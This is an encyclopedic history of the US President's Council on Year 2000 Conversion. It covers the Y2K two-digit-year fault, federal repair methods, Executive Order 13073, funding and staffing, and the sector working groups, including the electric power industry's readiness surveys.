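# The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and the assignment of a risk before it did harm

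## The two-digit year and why no agency owned the problem

The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion was a United States government body that worked from February 1998 to March 2000. President Bill Clinton created it under a single chair, John Koskinen, to coordinate the country's response to the Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Computers that stored the year as two digits might read 2000 as 1900 and then fail or give wrong results. The problem affected every federal agency and every industry, but it had not yet caused a disaster when the Council began work.

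### The fault

A program that stores years as two digits correctly calculates the age of someone born in 1950 as 99 − 50 = 49 in 1999, but in 2000 it gets 00 − 50 = −50 instead of 50. Zachary Loeb (2026) uses this example in *New Initials, Old Issues* and lists three possible results. The system might carry on unharmed, since much of what computers do doesn't involve dates. It might accept the number as correct and store it, spreading the error through a database. Or it might stop. Loeb adds that it was next to impossible to predict which would happen to a particular system, so owners had to check their systems one at a time.

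The least intuitive of these outcomes, wrong data that nobody notices, had already happened well before 2000. Neumann's *Computer-Related Risks* records that Mary Bandar, aged 104, was invited to kindergarten in 1992 because someone had searched a database for people born in 1988 and the software kept only the last two digits of the year. A man's car insurance tripled when he turned 101, because the insurer's program took his age as 1 and rated him as a teenager. The date could also stop a system, as in 1993, when, according to a TIME timeline, staff at NORAD, the North American air defence command, turned their computer clocks forward to 1 January 2000 and the missile alert system crashed.

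Programs use the year for more than calculating ages. They also sort records by date and compare dates, and in both operations year 00 falls before year 99. The New York Review of Books explained in a 1999 article that leap years added a complication. The year 1900 had 365 days and 2000 had 366, so a computer that took 00 for 1900 might reject 29 February. Many machines, such as video recorders and car engines, were safe because they counted elapsed time and did not track the year.

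### Where the two digits came from

Before computers, businesses and government offices kept records on punch cards. The standard card had eighty columns, each holding one character, so leaving out the "19" in a year saved two columns. Early programmers copied the card layout, and they also had to save memory because it was expensive. According to The New York Review of Books, working memory cost about a million times as much per unit in 1960 as in 1999. The same article mentions an economist who argued that two digits would have been the rational choice in the 1950s even counting the full cost of repairs, because the value of the early savings compounded.

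The cost of memory explains two-digit years in the 1950s but not much later. The practice continued after memory became cheap because companies with working two-digit files had good reason to leave them alone, and any new program had to read those files. Some new software still used two-digit years well into the 1990s.

Standards formalized the two-digit year. *FIPS PUB 4, Calendar Date* (1968), a Federal Information Processing Standard, prescribed a date format for data passing between agencies and encouraged agencies to use it internally too. By Loeb's account, the format was a six-digit code, with a longer year allowed where the data covered more than one century. The industry counterpart was ANSI X3.30-1971, from the American National Standards Institute. A draft of it, American National Standards Committee X3's *Representation for Calendar Date for Machine-to-Machine Data Interchange*,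 appeared for comment in January 1970. It specified that the year "shall be represented by the two low order digits" and reserved four digits for "certain applications". The final version made four digits the default but let users cut them to two or even one. The National Bureau of Standards' *Representation for Calendar Date and Ordinal Date for Information Interchange* (1988) kept that option. The government did not revise the standard again until November 1998, when it issued NIST's *Representation of Calendar Date for Information Interchange* (1998), in part to carry out the Council's objectives.

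The standards probably formalized an existing practice more than they created a new one. According to TIME's *The History And The Hype*, IBM had already made two-digit years the norm with its System/360 computers, which dominated the 1960s, although the business programming language COBOL could handle four-digit years from the late 1950s.

Robert Bemer, then at IBM, had given COBOL that ability, and Bemer also published the first warnings. The earliest, *What's the Date?* (1971), is a short article in a Honeywell company journal, mostly about whether the day, the month or the year should come first. A note at the end mentions the option of shortening the year and advises "extreme caution" in using it "for mechanical processing", but does not mention the year 2000. In the magazine *Interface Age* in 1979, Bemer warned explicitly that a program without the first two digits "may fail from ambiguity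 in the year 2000", as quoted by Loeb. TIME reports that both warnings met with derision.

TIME also reports that Bemer and 47 colleagues lobbied for the four-digit year from 1960. In a July 1970 memo among his papers, however, Bemer drafted a directive for General Electric, by then his employer, to put its date fields in year, month, day order. The draft gave the machine format as six digits, leaving two for the year. Even Bemer, who saw the problem first, seems to have considered the order of the digits more pressing that year than a four-digit year.

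Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer operator who later became the best-known campaigner on Y2K, raised the two-digit year problem with a manager in 1978. He recalled in an oral history from Columbia Engineering that the manager told him the problem was 22 years off and "somebody will fix it by then".

### How repair worked

Repair meant finding date faults, correcting them and testing the corrections before the faults caused a failure. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for agencies from the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, set out the federal method. An agency first had to win over its senior managers, then list every system with its programs, files, owners and connections. Listing them could be slow because many government systems were 20 to 25 years old, poorly documented and written in obsolete languages, and some organisations no longer had the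 source code, the text that programmers write and can edit.

The next step was assessment, which was largely triage. GAO doubted that agencies had the time or the people to repair everything, so it told them to sort their systems into those they must convert, those they should convert, and those that could wait. The first group were the mission-critical systems, which GAO defined as those "supporting a core business activity or process". Each agency decided which of its systems met that definition. This discretion mattered because the government later measured its progress by counting mission-critical systems.

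A cheaper policy for the lowest-priority systems, known as fix on failure, was to leave them alone and correct them only if they broke. This is sensible enough for a program that prints a wrong date on an internal report, but it is a poor policy for a power station. The New York Review of Books expected some of the poorest countries to end up using it for power stations anyway because they lacked programmers.

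Correction took two main forms. The first, expansion, widened the year field to four digits, so that 1 July 1967, previously stored as 670701, became 19670701. This removed the ambiguity for good, but every program that read the file had to change at the same time or use a "bridge", a small program that translated between the old and new formats. *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem*, an article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's* in May 1998, called expansion the slowest and riskiest choice. It advised organisations with large applications and no work under way to avoid expansion unless they had no alternative.

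Windowing, the second form, left the files as they were and added a rule to the program. The programmer picked a pivot year, such as 30, and the program placed two-digit years from 30 upwards in the 1900s and lower ones in the 2000s. Under that rule 50 means 1950 and 00 means 2000, so the age comes out as 50 again. ESJ's *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (1999) gives the examples of 68 becoming 1968 and 13 becoming 2013. A window spans only a hundred years, so it would not have prevented Mary Bandar's invitation, and a fixed pivot of 30 stops working in 2030. For systems that nobody could safely alter, programmers could shift the dates back by 28 years. The House Office of Inspector General noted that the calendar repeats after 28 years, including weekdays and leap years, so such a system could run through 2000 with its date set to 1972.

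Testing was the largest part of the work. GAO warned that it might take more than a year and over half of the budget, since each correction could introduce new errors and a system that worked alone could still fail when connected to others. Agencies often needed separate computers for testing because they did not want to set the clock forward on machines that were paying pensions. GAO estimated that formal tests catch about 80 to 90 per cent of software errors and that the rest appear in use, so the guide also called for contingency plans, such as manual procedures, for mission-critical systems.

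This method worked poorly for embedded chips, which are processors built into equipment such as pumps, lifts and medical devices. *The Year 2000* (1998), a draft OECD report, estimated that there were up to 25 billion worldwide, while The New York Review of Books put the number at about 50 billion. Most estimates held that only one to three per cent would fail, but nobody had a list of where the chips were. They were in heating plants and telephone switches that the computer department had never managed. Owners usually could not read the code and relied on the supplier's word, which the OECD warned might be wrong. Some faults were in the clock circuit itself, and fixing them required a new circuit board.

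It was also not obvious from the outside whether a device used the date. Jeanne Sheldon, who tested software at Microsoft, described to The New York Review of Books an assembly line that measures its speed in items per unit of elapsed time. If the elapsed time turns negative, the line shuts down, and its owner may never have known that a calendar was involved. Sheldon thought that restarting the controlling computers would fix it. The practical way to find such problems was to set the clock forward and watch. When Chrysler did this at a plant, most of the car-making machinery ran normally, but the security system failed and employees could not open the doors for several hours.

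### The ownership gap

GAO's guide assigned responsibility by stating that "every organization, whether federal or private, must ensure" that its own systems were ready. This was workable for each organisation's own code, because the owner had the authority to change it and would suffer if it failed.

But few systems worked alone. As De Jager described it, changing one program to four-digit years means changing its inputs, which are another program's outputs, so that program has to change too, and so on until the chain reaches an outside supplier. In the federal government, the chain crossed legal boundaries. In GAO's example, the Social Security Administration depended on data from state systems for disability insurance, so a failure at that connection could delay payments even if the federal computers worked perfectly.

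Two organisations could each repair their systems properly and still misread each other's dates. Microsoft's technical notes show how this could happen with two of its own products. For birthdays, Outlook assumed that a two-digit year fell between 95 years before the current date and five years after it. Older versions of Word, when sorting a table, read 00 as 2000 and every other pair of digits as a year in the 1900s. In 1999, therefore, 03 meant 2003 in Outlook and 1903 in Word. Neither rule was a mistake, but somebody had to get the two organisations to agree on one, and neither could order the other to change.

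The official definition of compliance had the same gap. Under the federal purchasing rules that GAO reprinted, a product was "Year 2000 compliant" if it handled dates accurately "to the extent that other information technology" used with it exchanged dates properly. This is fair in a contract, since a vendor can't be responsible for data from systems it doesn't control. But across the whole economy, every product could be compliant while no one was responsible for the connections between them.

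By the summer of 1998, GAO considered flawed data from other governments and companies a greater threat than faulty code inside government systems, according to Route Fifty's *GAO: Beware data exchanges* (1998). The article also reported that some mission-critical systems might not be ready unless agencies agreed on date formats with every partner. GAO's guide recommended that agencies notify their partners, filter incoming data and plan for the possibility that no data would arrive. These measures could partly protect an agency, but they could not repair its partners' systems.

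Besides exchanging data, agencies relied on outside services. The OECD pointed out that however well a government prepared its own computers, it would still depend on electricity, telephones, transport and supplies. In the United States, "a complex array of public and private enterprises" provided these services, according to GAO testimony from August 1998. A federal department could not inspect its power company's control systems, and the power company relied on telephone lines it did not own. Inside government, a subcommittee of agencies' chief information officers provided some coordination by collecting good practice, but its remit did not extend to the electricity supply. The OECD found that many member countries had left the problem to individual agencies and their existing budgets. It concluded that Y2K needed "a central strategic capacity", mainly because the systems were interdependent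 and tests had to involve several parties at once.

### An unusual kind of risk

Y2K, however, had a known and fixed date, which almost no other large risk has. Late software projects normally ship late, but this deadline could not move, and programmers told The New York Review of Books that this made them fix the urgent faults and leave the niceties. Systems that process future dates also reached 2000 early, which gave advance notice of problems. In 1996 Visa told its member banks not to issue cards that expired after December 1999. It lifted the restriction in late 1997, and the first cards marked 00 caused scattered trouble early in 1998 and little afterwards, which gave the card industry a partial rehearsal for the transition.

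The cause was equally plain, and so was the cure: GAO called the problem "not technically challenging" but "massive and complex". There was no adversary either. A date fault does not look for another way in once someone has corrected it, so finished work stayed finished, which is not true of computer security or of war. (Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia, did recall signs that a group of hackers planned to flood websites with traffic at midnight, but that was a separate danger that happened to share the date.)

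Any one date field was simple to fix, but nobody knew how widespread the problem was. The fields were scattered through billions of lines of code and an unknown number of devices. No single agency owned most of the code or devices.

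## How the Council was created and what its chair could do

The first federal agencies to work on Y2K were those whose programs calculated furthest into the future. The Social Security Administration, which makes long-range actuarial forecasts, discovered in 1989 that its systems could not handle the change from 1999 to 2000. The Federal Housing Administration found the same fault around 1993 in calculations for seven-year debt. Koskinen (1998) gave both examples in *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* and said such agencies got a significant head start. According to GAO figures published in Washington Technology (1997), Social Security rated 71 per cent of its mission-critical systems compliant by May 1997, compared with 21 per cent for the other large agencies combined. Most agencies had no early failure to learn from, so somebody had to persuade them to start work.

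### From a working group to a "czar"

In 1995, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the President's budget and oversees how agencies are run, formed an interagency working group on Y2K. The group, chaired by an official from Social Security, drafted standard contract language so that agencies would stop buying products with the fault. It could advise agencies but could not make them act.

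Stephen Horn, a California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on government management, held the first congressional hearing on the subject on 16 April 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*. That hearing and another in May showed that major departments were still doing their initial planning and that most agencies had not finished listing their code, as Nunno (1999) reported in *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*.

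Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, wrote to Clinton about the problem on 31 July 1996, according to his own Senate statement, which Nuri (1998) reposted to a mailing list. That summer Moynihan suggested that one person take charge. The first Y2K bill followed in September and proposed a commission to study the problem and report to the President. Clinton did not appoint anyone, and the commission was not created.

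OMB preferred to leave the work with the agencies. OMB's *Getting Federal Computers Ready for 2000* (1997), published that February, assumed that senior managers would do whatever was necessary once they knew that a failure would stop their agencies from carrying out their functions. The chief information officers, whose posts Congress had created in every agency a year earlier, would lead the work. OMB estimated the cost at $2.3 billion and was "confident that the problem will be solved without disruption of Federal programs". The same month, GAO added Y2K to its high-risk list of government operations especially vulnerable to waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement.

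The agencies' own reports soon undermined OMB's assumption. Six of the 24 major agencies missed the deadline for identifying which mission-critical systems needed work, according to Route Fifty's *Hill calls for 2000 czar* (1997). The Transportation Department planned to test its systems in December 1999 and start using them in January 2000, after the old ones would have failed. The Office of Personnel Management planned to start testing in November 1999. Managers in these agencies knew about the problem, since they had scheduled work on it, but they still did not hurry.

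Horn and Constance Morella, a Maryland Republican who chaired the House technology subcommittee, pressed this point at a joint hearing on 10 July 1997. Sally Katzen, the OMB official responsible for information policy, answered that top agency officials were already at work and that "a dose of medicine administered at a central point will not solve the problem". Katzen was right that no central office could rewrite the agencies' code, but Horn and Morella were asking for somebody to make the agencies hurry, which a central office could do.

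Five days later Horn, Morella and two Democrats, Carolyn Maloney and Bart Gordon, wrote to the White House. They wanted a single person in charge, more publicity from the President and an executive order telling agencies to give repair the highest priority. Until then, the administration had answered such requests by saying the job was Katzen's.

Senator Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican who had been holding hearings on the readiness of banks, wrote to Clinton in November 1997 to complain of a lack of national leadership. He suggested a "czar" to oversee federal repairs and start a joint effort with private industry, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Three months later, Clinton signed an order covering both. It is not clear why he agreed then, eighteen months after Moynihan's letter. Koskinen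 later said only that the President "ultimately" decided he needed someone to coordinate the work.

### What took the place of a disaster

Governments often create an office like the Council in response to a catastrophe. By February 1998, Y2K had produced some odd letters, rejected cards and alarming test results, but nothing close to a catastrophe, so the pressure to create the Council had to come from something else.

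Much of it came from the fixed date, which made delay easy to see. Nobody needed a forecast or an expert to know that the Transportation Department's schedule was hopeless. When a risk has no date, an official can always argue that the work can wait another year.

The fault was also easy to demonstrate. Clock tests like those at NORAD and Chrysler could convince a manager who would not have believed a consultant. But the tests could not show how much damage all the faults would do together, and Koskinen admitted in July 1998 that nobody had enough hard data to estimate that.

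Congress and its auditors kept officials' attention on the Year 2000 problem. OMB wrote its February 1997 strategy because an appropriations law required one. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), committees held more than 100 hearings in four years, and GAO produced over 160 reports and testimony statements.

Legal pressure had a more mixed effect. In November 1997 Bennett introduced a bill to make publicly traded companies disclose more about their readiness, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, redoubled its own efforts while the bill was pending. Company reports in March 1998 still disclosed disappointingly little. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, many companies privately preferred an SEC fine to a fall in their share price. Fear of lawsuits also made suppliers reluctant to answer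 their customers' questions.

GAO judged in 2000 that the government had been "slow initially", and the dates support this. The Council had under 23 months from the signing of the order to the rollover, and Koskinen did not start until 9 March 1998, about a month after the signing. OMB had by then brought forward its deadline for correcting code from December to September 1998, so Koskinen arrived about six months before that stage was due to end. Koskinen could push agencies through the work and rearrange their priorities, but it was too late to change the method of repair or to set a common date format that every agency and company could have used from the start. In 1997, Cathy Hotka of the National Retail Federation had told Washington Technology that a menu of standard fixes would have been useful five years earlier, but that retailers now had to do the work without the government's help.

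### The order, clause by clause

*Executive Order 13073* (Clinton, 1998) began with four policies for federal agencies. They were to assure that "no critical Federal program experiences disruption" because of Y2K, assist state, local and tribal governments whose systems exchanged services with federal ones, cooperate with private operators of critical systems such as banks, telephone networks and power plants, and raise awareness among their foreign counterparts. Agencies were thus required to achieve a result only for federal programs. They were to offer help and discussion to the owners of other systems, because the President could not order a bank or a foreign ministry to repair anything.

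Section 2 established the Council and made its chair an Assistant to the President, the senior rank on the White House staff. The Council had one representative from each executive department and from any other agency the chair chose to include. The chair also appointed the vice chair, Katzen, who had argued against a central remedy seven months earlier.

The chair had four duties:

- to oversee agencies' activities so that their systems would "operate smoothly through the year 2000"
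- to be the executive branch's chief spokesperson on Y2K, at home and abroad
- to coordinate federal policy on it with state, local and tribal governments
- to "promote appropriate Federal roles" in relation to the private sector.

The order used weaker verbs for systems further from federal control, from "oversee" for the agencies to "promote" for industry. Even "oversee" is weaker than "direct", and the order did not say what the chair could do about an agency that fell behind.

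The chair and the director of OMB had to report jointly to the President at least once a quarter on the agencies' progress. This tied the chair to the office that controlled budgets. Because the two had to agree on a single account of each department's progress, a department could not easily play one off against the other.

The chair could "identify such resources from agencies" as the work required, and agency heads had to "cooperate to the fullest extent" by supplying information, support and personnel on request. The order qualified both provisions with "consistent with applicable law", so the chair could borrow people but could not spend money that Congress had approved for other purposes. Agency heads also had to give Y2K "the highest priority attention", much as the four House members had asked in July 1997.

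The membership clause was less conspicuous but probably as important. It required each department to send someone "with sufficient authority and experience to commit agency resources". Members of interagency committees often have to consult their superiors before they can commit to anything. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*, Koskinen recalled telling agency heads to appoint anyone they liked, provided the person knew the agency broadly and could make decisions on the spot. There was no time to check with headquarters.

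The remaining clauses required ten existing councils, including the National Security Council, to assist the chair on request. They also specified that the order created no rights enforceable in court, so a citizen could not sue an agency for failing to give Y2K the highest priority.

The chair could not issue regulations, impose fines or inspect a company's systems. The order gave the Council no money and no permanent staff, so it depended on what the agencies lent. Two weeks into the job, Koskinen acknowledged in testimony to the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services that in many places the Council had no authority even to demand information (*Year 2000 Readiness of HUD, Treasury, and Federal Financial Regulatory Agencies*, 1998).

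### How Koskinen used the post

Koskinen had been OMB's deputy director for management from 1994 to 1997. There he changed how the government bought computer systems and coordinated the agencies during the government shutdowns of 1995. He therefore knew the people and how the departments worked, but he had been a senior official in the office that Congress blamed for the slow start. Koskinen suggested that he may also have been chosen because nobody else was willing to do the job.

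He began with what he called "Agency-of-the-Day Tours". At each agency he met the head, the deputy, the chief information officer and the people leading the repair work, and asked what the main risks were, what was preventing their removal and what contingency plans the agency needed. By July 1998 he had met the heads of 43 agencies. Clinton had told a Cabinet meeting that agency heads bore full responsibility for their own systems. The visits made that responsibility harder to delegate, because a secretary who had personally assured a presidential assistant that the work would be done could not later say it was the computer department's job.

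Koskinen attended the monthly senior management meetings of the agencies in most trouble. In July 1998 there were six: the Departments of Defense, Health and Human Services, Education, Transportation and Energy, and the Agency for International Development. He told reporters that he went not because he had "great new insights" but to make sure the agencies had whatever support they required.

The clearest sign that this attention had an effect is that agencies postponed other work. Repairs and new policies often need the same programmers, but an agency head finds it hard to delay a policy that the President or Congress wants. In 1998 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) persuaded Congress to postpone several provisions of a tax reform law because programming them would have jeopardised its Y2K work. The Health Care Financing Administration, which ran Medicare, announced that it would delay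 changes required by the Balanced Budget Act. The Federal Aviation Administration held back upgrades to its own systems. Koskinen could tell agencies that the White House supported their requests for delay, and he said that he was pressing others to make the same choice, but he could not order these delays and did not claim to have done so.

Independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Federal Communications Commission stand outside the executive departments and usually resist initiatives from the White House. The order did not name them as members, but Koskinen invited them, and by his later account in Government Executive they all agreed to join. This is consistent with his testimony at the time that by 24 March 1998 the SEC had agreed to send a member and the Federal Reserve was about to be invited. These agencies could examine banks, demand disclosures from listed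 companies and question telephone carriers, none of which the chair could do. The agencies kept those powers, but officials who held them were now on the Council.

When the law was the obstacle, the chair could only go to Congress. The Health Care Financing Administration relied on about 70 private contractors to process Medicare payments, but statutory limits on its contracts restricted how far it could check their progress. Koskinen told the banking committee that Congress might soon have to change these limits. The committee's chairman, Jim Leach, asked whether the government should refuse grants to organisations that could not prove they were ready, as a Canadian task force had proposed. Koskinen answered that agencies should first have "very focused conversations" with the organisations they funded.

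Much of this influence came from access to the President, who for a while gave his support mostly in private. Clinton gave his first major speech on Y2K at the National Academy of Sciences on 14 July 1998, more than five months after the order. According to Route Fifty's *President makes year 2000 stump speech* (1998), it was the administration's most public statement on the subject to that point and followed calls from Congress and industry for Clinton to be more outspoken.

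### The division of work with OMB

When the Council began, OMB was already collecting quarterly reports from the agencies and setting their deadlines. The Chief Information Officers Council, a forum of the agencies' technology chiefs, had taken over the 1995 working group and handled technical questions that affected more than one agency, such as purchasing rules, laboratory equipment, data exchanges with the states and telephone systems in government buildings. Koskinen told Congress that his Council should build on this work without duplicating it. He expected its "real contribution" to come from connecting agencies with organisations outside the federal government.

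In April 1998 GAO addressed eleven recommendations to the Council's chair, nine of them about overseeing federal agencies, but OMB carried out most of those nine. It told agencies to write contingency plans for their core business functions, required 41 more organisations to report their progress, and specified what agencies had to finish before they could report a stage as complete. The chair had the access and the public role, but OMB had the reporting forms and the budget, and agencies were used to obeying it. Nunno described the chair's appointment as a shift from decentralised to more centralised management. That is true of supervision, but agencies remained responsible for the repairs, as Katzen had wanted.

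GAO recorded all eleven recommendations as implemented, which makes the response look quicker and more complete than it was. GAO had asked for government-wide priorities that put the systems most important to health, safety, the economy and national security first. Koskinen replied that it was too early to make agencies rank their mission-critical systems further, Route Fifty reported in May 1998. OMB named 42 high-impact programs, such as food stamps and Medicare, in March 1999, eleven months after the recommendation and nine months before the rollover. Until then, the main ranking was each agency's own list of mission-critical systems, and those lists were not comparable. In May 1997, the Department of Veterans Affairs counted 11 such systems and the Defense Department counted 3,962.

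### Money

The government first paid for repairs out of existing budgets. OMB's 1997 policy was to redirect money from planned projects such as modernisation, since there was no point in upgrading a system that was going to fail. OMB's estimate of the total cost for 1996 to 2000 rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $2.8 billion that summer, $5 billion by July 1998 and $6.8 billion by March 1999. Outside firms had overestimated the cost. In 1997 the research firm Input put the federal bill as high as $12 billion, and the consulting firm Gartner Group put it as high as $60 billion.

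Late discoveries were the main difficulty, because an agency that found a fault in a test could not wait for the next annual budget to fix it. Clinton's budget for 1999 requested about $1 billion for planned Y2K work and about $3.2 billion for a separate fund that could cover Y2K among other emergencies. Senators Bennett and Ted Stevens proposed a fund of $2.25 billion for Y2K alone.

Almost everybody in Congress supported the spending in principle. Horn promised agencies "every dime you need" in June 1998, while blaming the executive branch for "two or three years of procrastination", according to Route Fifty's *Horn* (1998). Members disagreed over the accounting. Some House subcommittees moved the ordinary Y2K requests into the emergency fund, and a group of conservative Republicans then demanded cuts elsewhere to pay for it. In Route Fifty's *Squabbles over date code funding threaten fixes,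 year 2000 czar says* (1998), Koskinen warned of "a real problem" if the money was held up in the final budget negotiations. He said he did not mind which account it came from, as long as agencies had it on 1 October, the start of the fiscal year.

The final budget negotiations briefly delayed the Year 2000 fund, which Congress included in an omnibus spending law of 21 October 1998, three weeks into the fiscal year. The law provided $1.1 billion for the Defense Department and $2.25 billion for the rest of the government, a total of $3.35 billion, and required no offsetting cuts. Agencies applied to OMB, and Congress had 15 days to consider each request that OMB approved. The Council's chair had no control over the fund. By early April 1999, only $491 million of the civilian money was left.

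Koskinen later said that the fund had helped greatly in the last 15 months because it paid for needs that agencies discovered late. The Treasury told GAO that some of its critical systems would not have been ready without the emergency money and the freedom to move its own resources around. This is plausible, although departments have an incentive to tell auditors that extra money was necessary. The Treasury ran the IRS, which had perhaps the most complicated set of connected systems in the government, and Congress had already moved $376.7 million of the agency's development money into Y2K work for 1998.

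### Staff

Programmers who knew the old languages were in demand, and companies paid more than the government. At the March 1998 hearing, Leach said that a company in Iowa, his state, could not fill 400 openings for software engineers. He wanted the Council to support more visas for foreign specialists. Koskinen said that the agencies seemed comfortable with their staffing so far, that the wider shortage was not his immediate concern, and that agencies which finished early might later lend people to those still struggling.

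GAO was less comfortable. It reported in April 1998 that some agencies were having trouble finding and keeping qualified people, and it recommended that the chair write a personnel strategy. Koskinen never wrote one. The Council set up a working group on the workforce instead, and the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, relaxed a series of rules:

- Agencies could rehire retired federal employees for Y2K work without the usual cut in their salary or military pension.
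- They could make exceptions to the limits on overtime and other premium pay in emergencies that threatened life or property.
- They could keep critical Y2K posts out of early retirement schemes, with the Office's approval in certain circumstances.
- They could pay groups of programmers and engineers who were likely to leave up to 10 per cent extra, or up to 25 per cent with approval.

The Treasury credited these incentives with largely solving the staffing problem at the IRS. OMB gave the software industry some of the credit for averting the feared shortage of technicians, because its new tools partly automated finding and fixing faults in code. Both explanations could be true, and no one seems to have measured how much each contributed.

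### Criticism at the time

Hayes reports in *Year 2000 Council Gets Thumbs-Up from Industry* that industry analysts commonly responded "better late than never" when Clinton signed the order. Judith Draper, who directed Y2K work at a contractor repairing code for several agencies, said it would have been better a few years earlier. Koskinen did not dispute that time was short, and he told Congress that progress had to speed up.

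Others doubted the post was strong enough. Bob Cohen of the Information Technology Association of America, a trade body that had lobbied for White House leadership, thought success would depend on whether Koskinen could get the attention of Cabinet secretaries. GAO welcomed the appointment but wanted the Council to be stricter with agencies. It also found that the Council lacked the information to judge their progress, as Nextgov's *GAO gives Y2K council advice* (1998) reported. GAO recommended more reporting from more agencies, with independent checks of the reports.

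Koskinen answered that the Council would be more effective if it left responsibility with the agencies and supported those already doing the work. This made sense because an office that takes over a department's repair programme also takes over the blame for it, and the department's managers can then relax. With a few borrowed staff and 21 months left, the Council could not have run dozens of repair programmes anyway. But Koskinen's approach could work only as long as agency heads cared what the President's representative thought of them. In 1998 they had several reasons to care, including close scrutiny from Congress and quarterly reports on them from the budget office.

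By its September 2000 review, GAO had come round to a very favourable view, calling the chair's leadership "invaluable" and strong central leadership a "pivotal factor" in the government's success. The review drew partly on a meeting of 22 participants that included Koskinen, the Council's executive director, Horn, Morella and Bennett, all of whom had reason to think the effort had gone well. GAO was also using the example to argue for a permanent chief information officer for the whole government. OMB, which opposed that idea, agreed that leadership and coordination had been key but thought Y2K was easier than most problems because it was finite and had a fixed deadline. It noted that the Council had dealt with a single issue for a limited time, and doubted the same approach would necessarily work for computer security, where the threat keeps changing.

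## Sector working groups and the law that let companies share information

Koskinen's influence over federal agencies came from the White House, Congress and the budget office, but none of these gave him much influence over a power company or a hospital. The Council reached them through organisations they already dealt with, mostly national trade associations.

### Choosing the sectors

At an early meeting, Council members spent an afternoon listing the areas outside the federal government where computer failures would cause serious problems for the country. Koskinen recalled in Government Executive that they quickly listed electricity, telecommunications, finance and transport, and then kept finding more. They ended up with 25, including drug companies, chemical plants, water treatment, and state and local government. They chose them by how much harm a failure would do, which was sensible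 because for most industries nobody yet knew how likely a failure was.

In April 1998, GAO recommended that the Council take a sector-by-sector approach. By GAO's later count, the Council set up more than 25 working groups, which formed partnerships with over 250 organisations.

One or more federal agencies led each group. The Federal Reserve coordinated finance, the Energy Department worked with the electricity, oil and gas companies, and the Transportation Department covered airlines, railways and roads. The lead agency asked the industry's trade associations to organise the work among their members. Many associations objected that they lobbied and wrote policy papers but had never run an operation. They also doubted that the government had come to help rather than give orders.

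The associations were useful because they already had member lists and regular contact with members, and a company risked less by admitting to an association than to a regulator that it was late. They surveyed their members' progress, passed on technical fixes and helped plan for failures. But a group usually learned only what companies chose to report.

Sharing fixes could save much repeated work. For example, the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs ran a website where hospitals could check whether medical equipment was compliant. It received about 317,000 inquiries between April 1998 and September 1999, according to GAO.

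The surveys varied in quality, so in January 1999 Koskinen gave Council members a list of what to include when they reported on their sectors. The list included who had conducted each survey, how many organisations they had asked and how many had replied. Koskinen told GAO that some associations had begun to publish the names of participants and that more of their members had then taken part.

### Electric power from the first letter to the last report

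Every other sector needed electricity. About 3,200 utilities supplied the United States; about 700 of them generated power, and the rest bought it and delivered it to customers. Three grids connected the utilities of North America. Operators in each grid had to match supply to demand from moment to moment, because a fault in one place could spread to others. Automatic relays and circuit breakers limited such faults, but many contained embedded chips that might misread the date.

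The Energy Department led the working group, but it told the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem in June 1998 that it had no authority to make utilities comply. State commissions regulated prices and reliability, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act only on the safety of nuclear plants. The department therefore turned to the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), a voluntary non-profit body that set operating standards for the grids. The industry had formed NERC in 1968, after a spreading blackout left almost 30 million people without power.

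In May 1998 the department wrote to NERC asking for a first assessment of the industry's progress by September 1998, and for assurance by July 1999 that the electric systems were ready to operate into 2000. In July 1998, the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion opened a national campaign on Y2K by focusing on the electric power industry.

The industry knew little about its own condition at the time. For its June hearing, the Senate committee surveyed ten large electricity, oil and gas companies. All ten expected to finish in time, although only two had finished assessing their systems. None had completed its contingency plans, and none could give the status of its suppliers.

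NERC described its method in a January 1999 report to the department, which the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works reprinted in *Senate Hearing 106-44* (1999). From July 1998, NERC sent a monthly spreadsheet to the roughly 200 organisations that owned, operated or monitored the main power systems. They reported how much of their inventory, assessment, and repair and testing they had completed, and when they expected to finish. A system counted as ready if it was suitable for continued use in 2000, even if it still handled some dates incorrectly. Four trade associations collected similar information from about 3,000 local distributors, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's association, did so for the reactors.

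NERC published a list of the organisations that had replied but promised never to link their names to their answers. This exposed utilities that ignored the survey without exposing those that admitted to being late. It probably helped participation, which rose from 144 of the 200 or so main organisations in August 1998 to 194 of 198 in November. But the promise also meant that customers could not use the survey to find out whether their own supplier was behind.

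The published averages showed steady progress, but slower than planned. Repair and testing went from 28 per cent complete in August to 44 per cent at the end of November. An even pace towards the industry's target of finishing by 31 May 1999 would have brought it to 52 per cent by that point. The Senate committee thought the figures published in the autumn did not justify the optimistic tone of NERC's summary. It was particularly concerned that 34 per cent of the firms had no written plan.

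GAO's *Readiness of the Electric Power Industry*, published in April 1999, found that 46 per cent of the main power organisations expected to miss the June 1999 target for being ready, including 16 per cent that would not be ready until the last three months of the year. Twenty of the 66 nuclear plants also expected to miss the target. It was unclear how ready the local distributors were. NERC counted 2,821 of 2,888 as participants, but GAO reported that about 73 per cent of municipal distributors and 23 per cent of cooperatives had not given their status. Distributors could apparently take part without reporting their progress.

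NERC contacted most of the utilities that expected to finish repairs more than a month late. Nearly all of them had only a few items left, and some were waiting for a plant's next scheduled shutdown or for parts from a supplier. NERC's criteria for an acceptable programme included a written plan, a responsible senior executive and quarterly briefings for the board. NERC also planned to watch the facilities most at risk more closely and to contact their chief executives.

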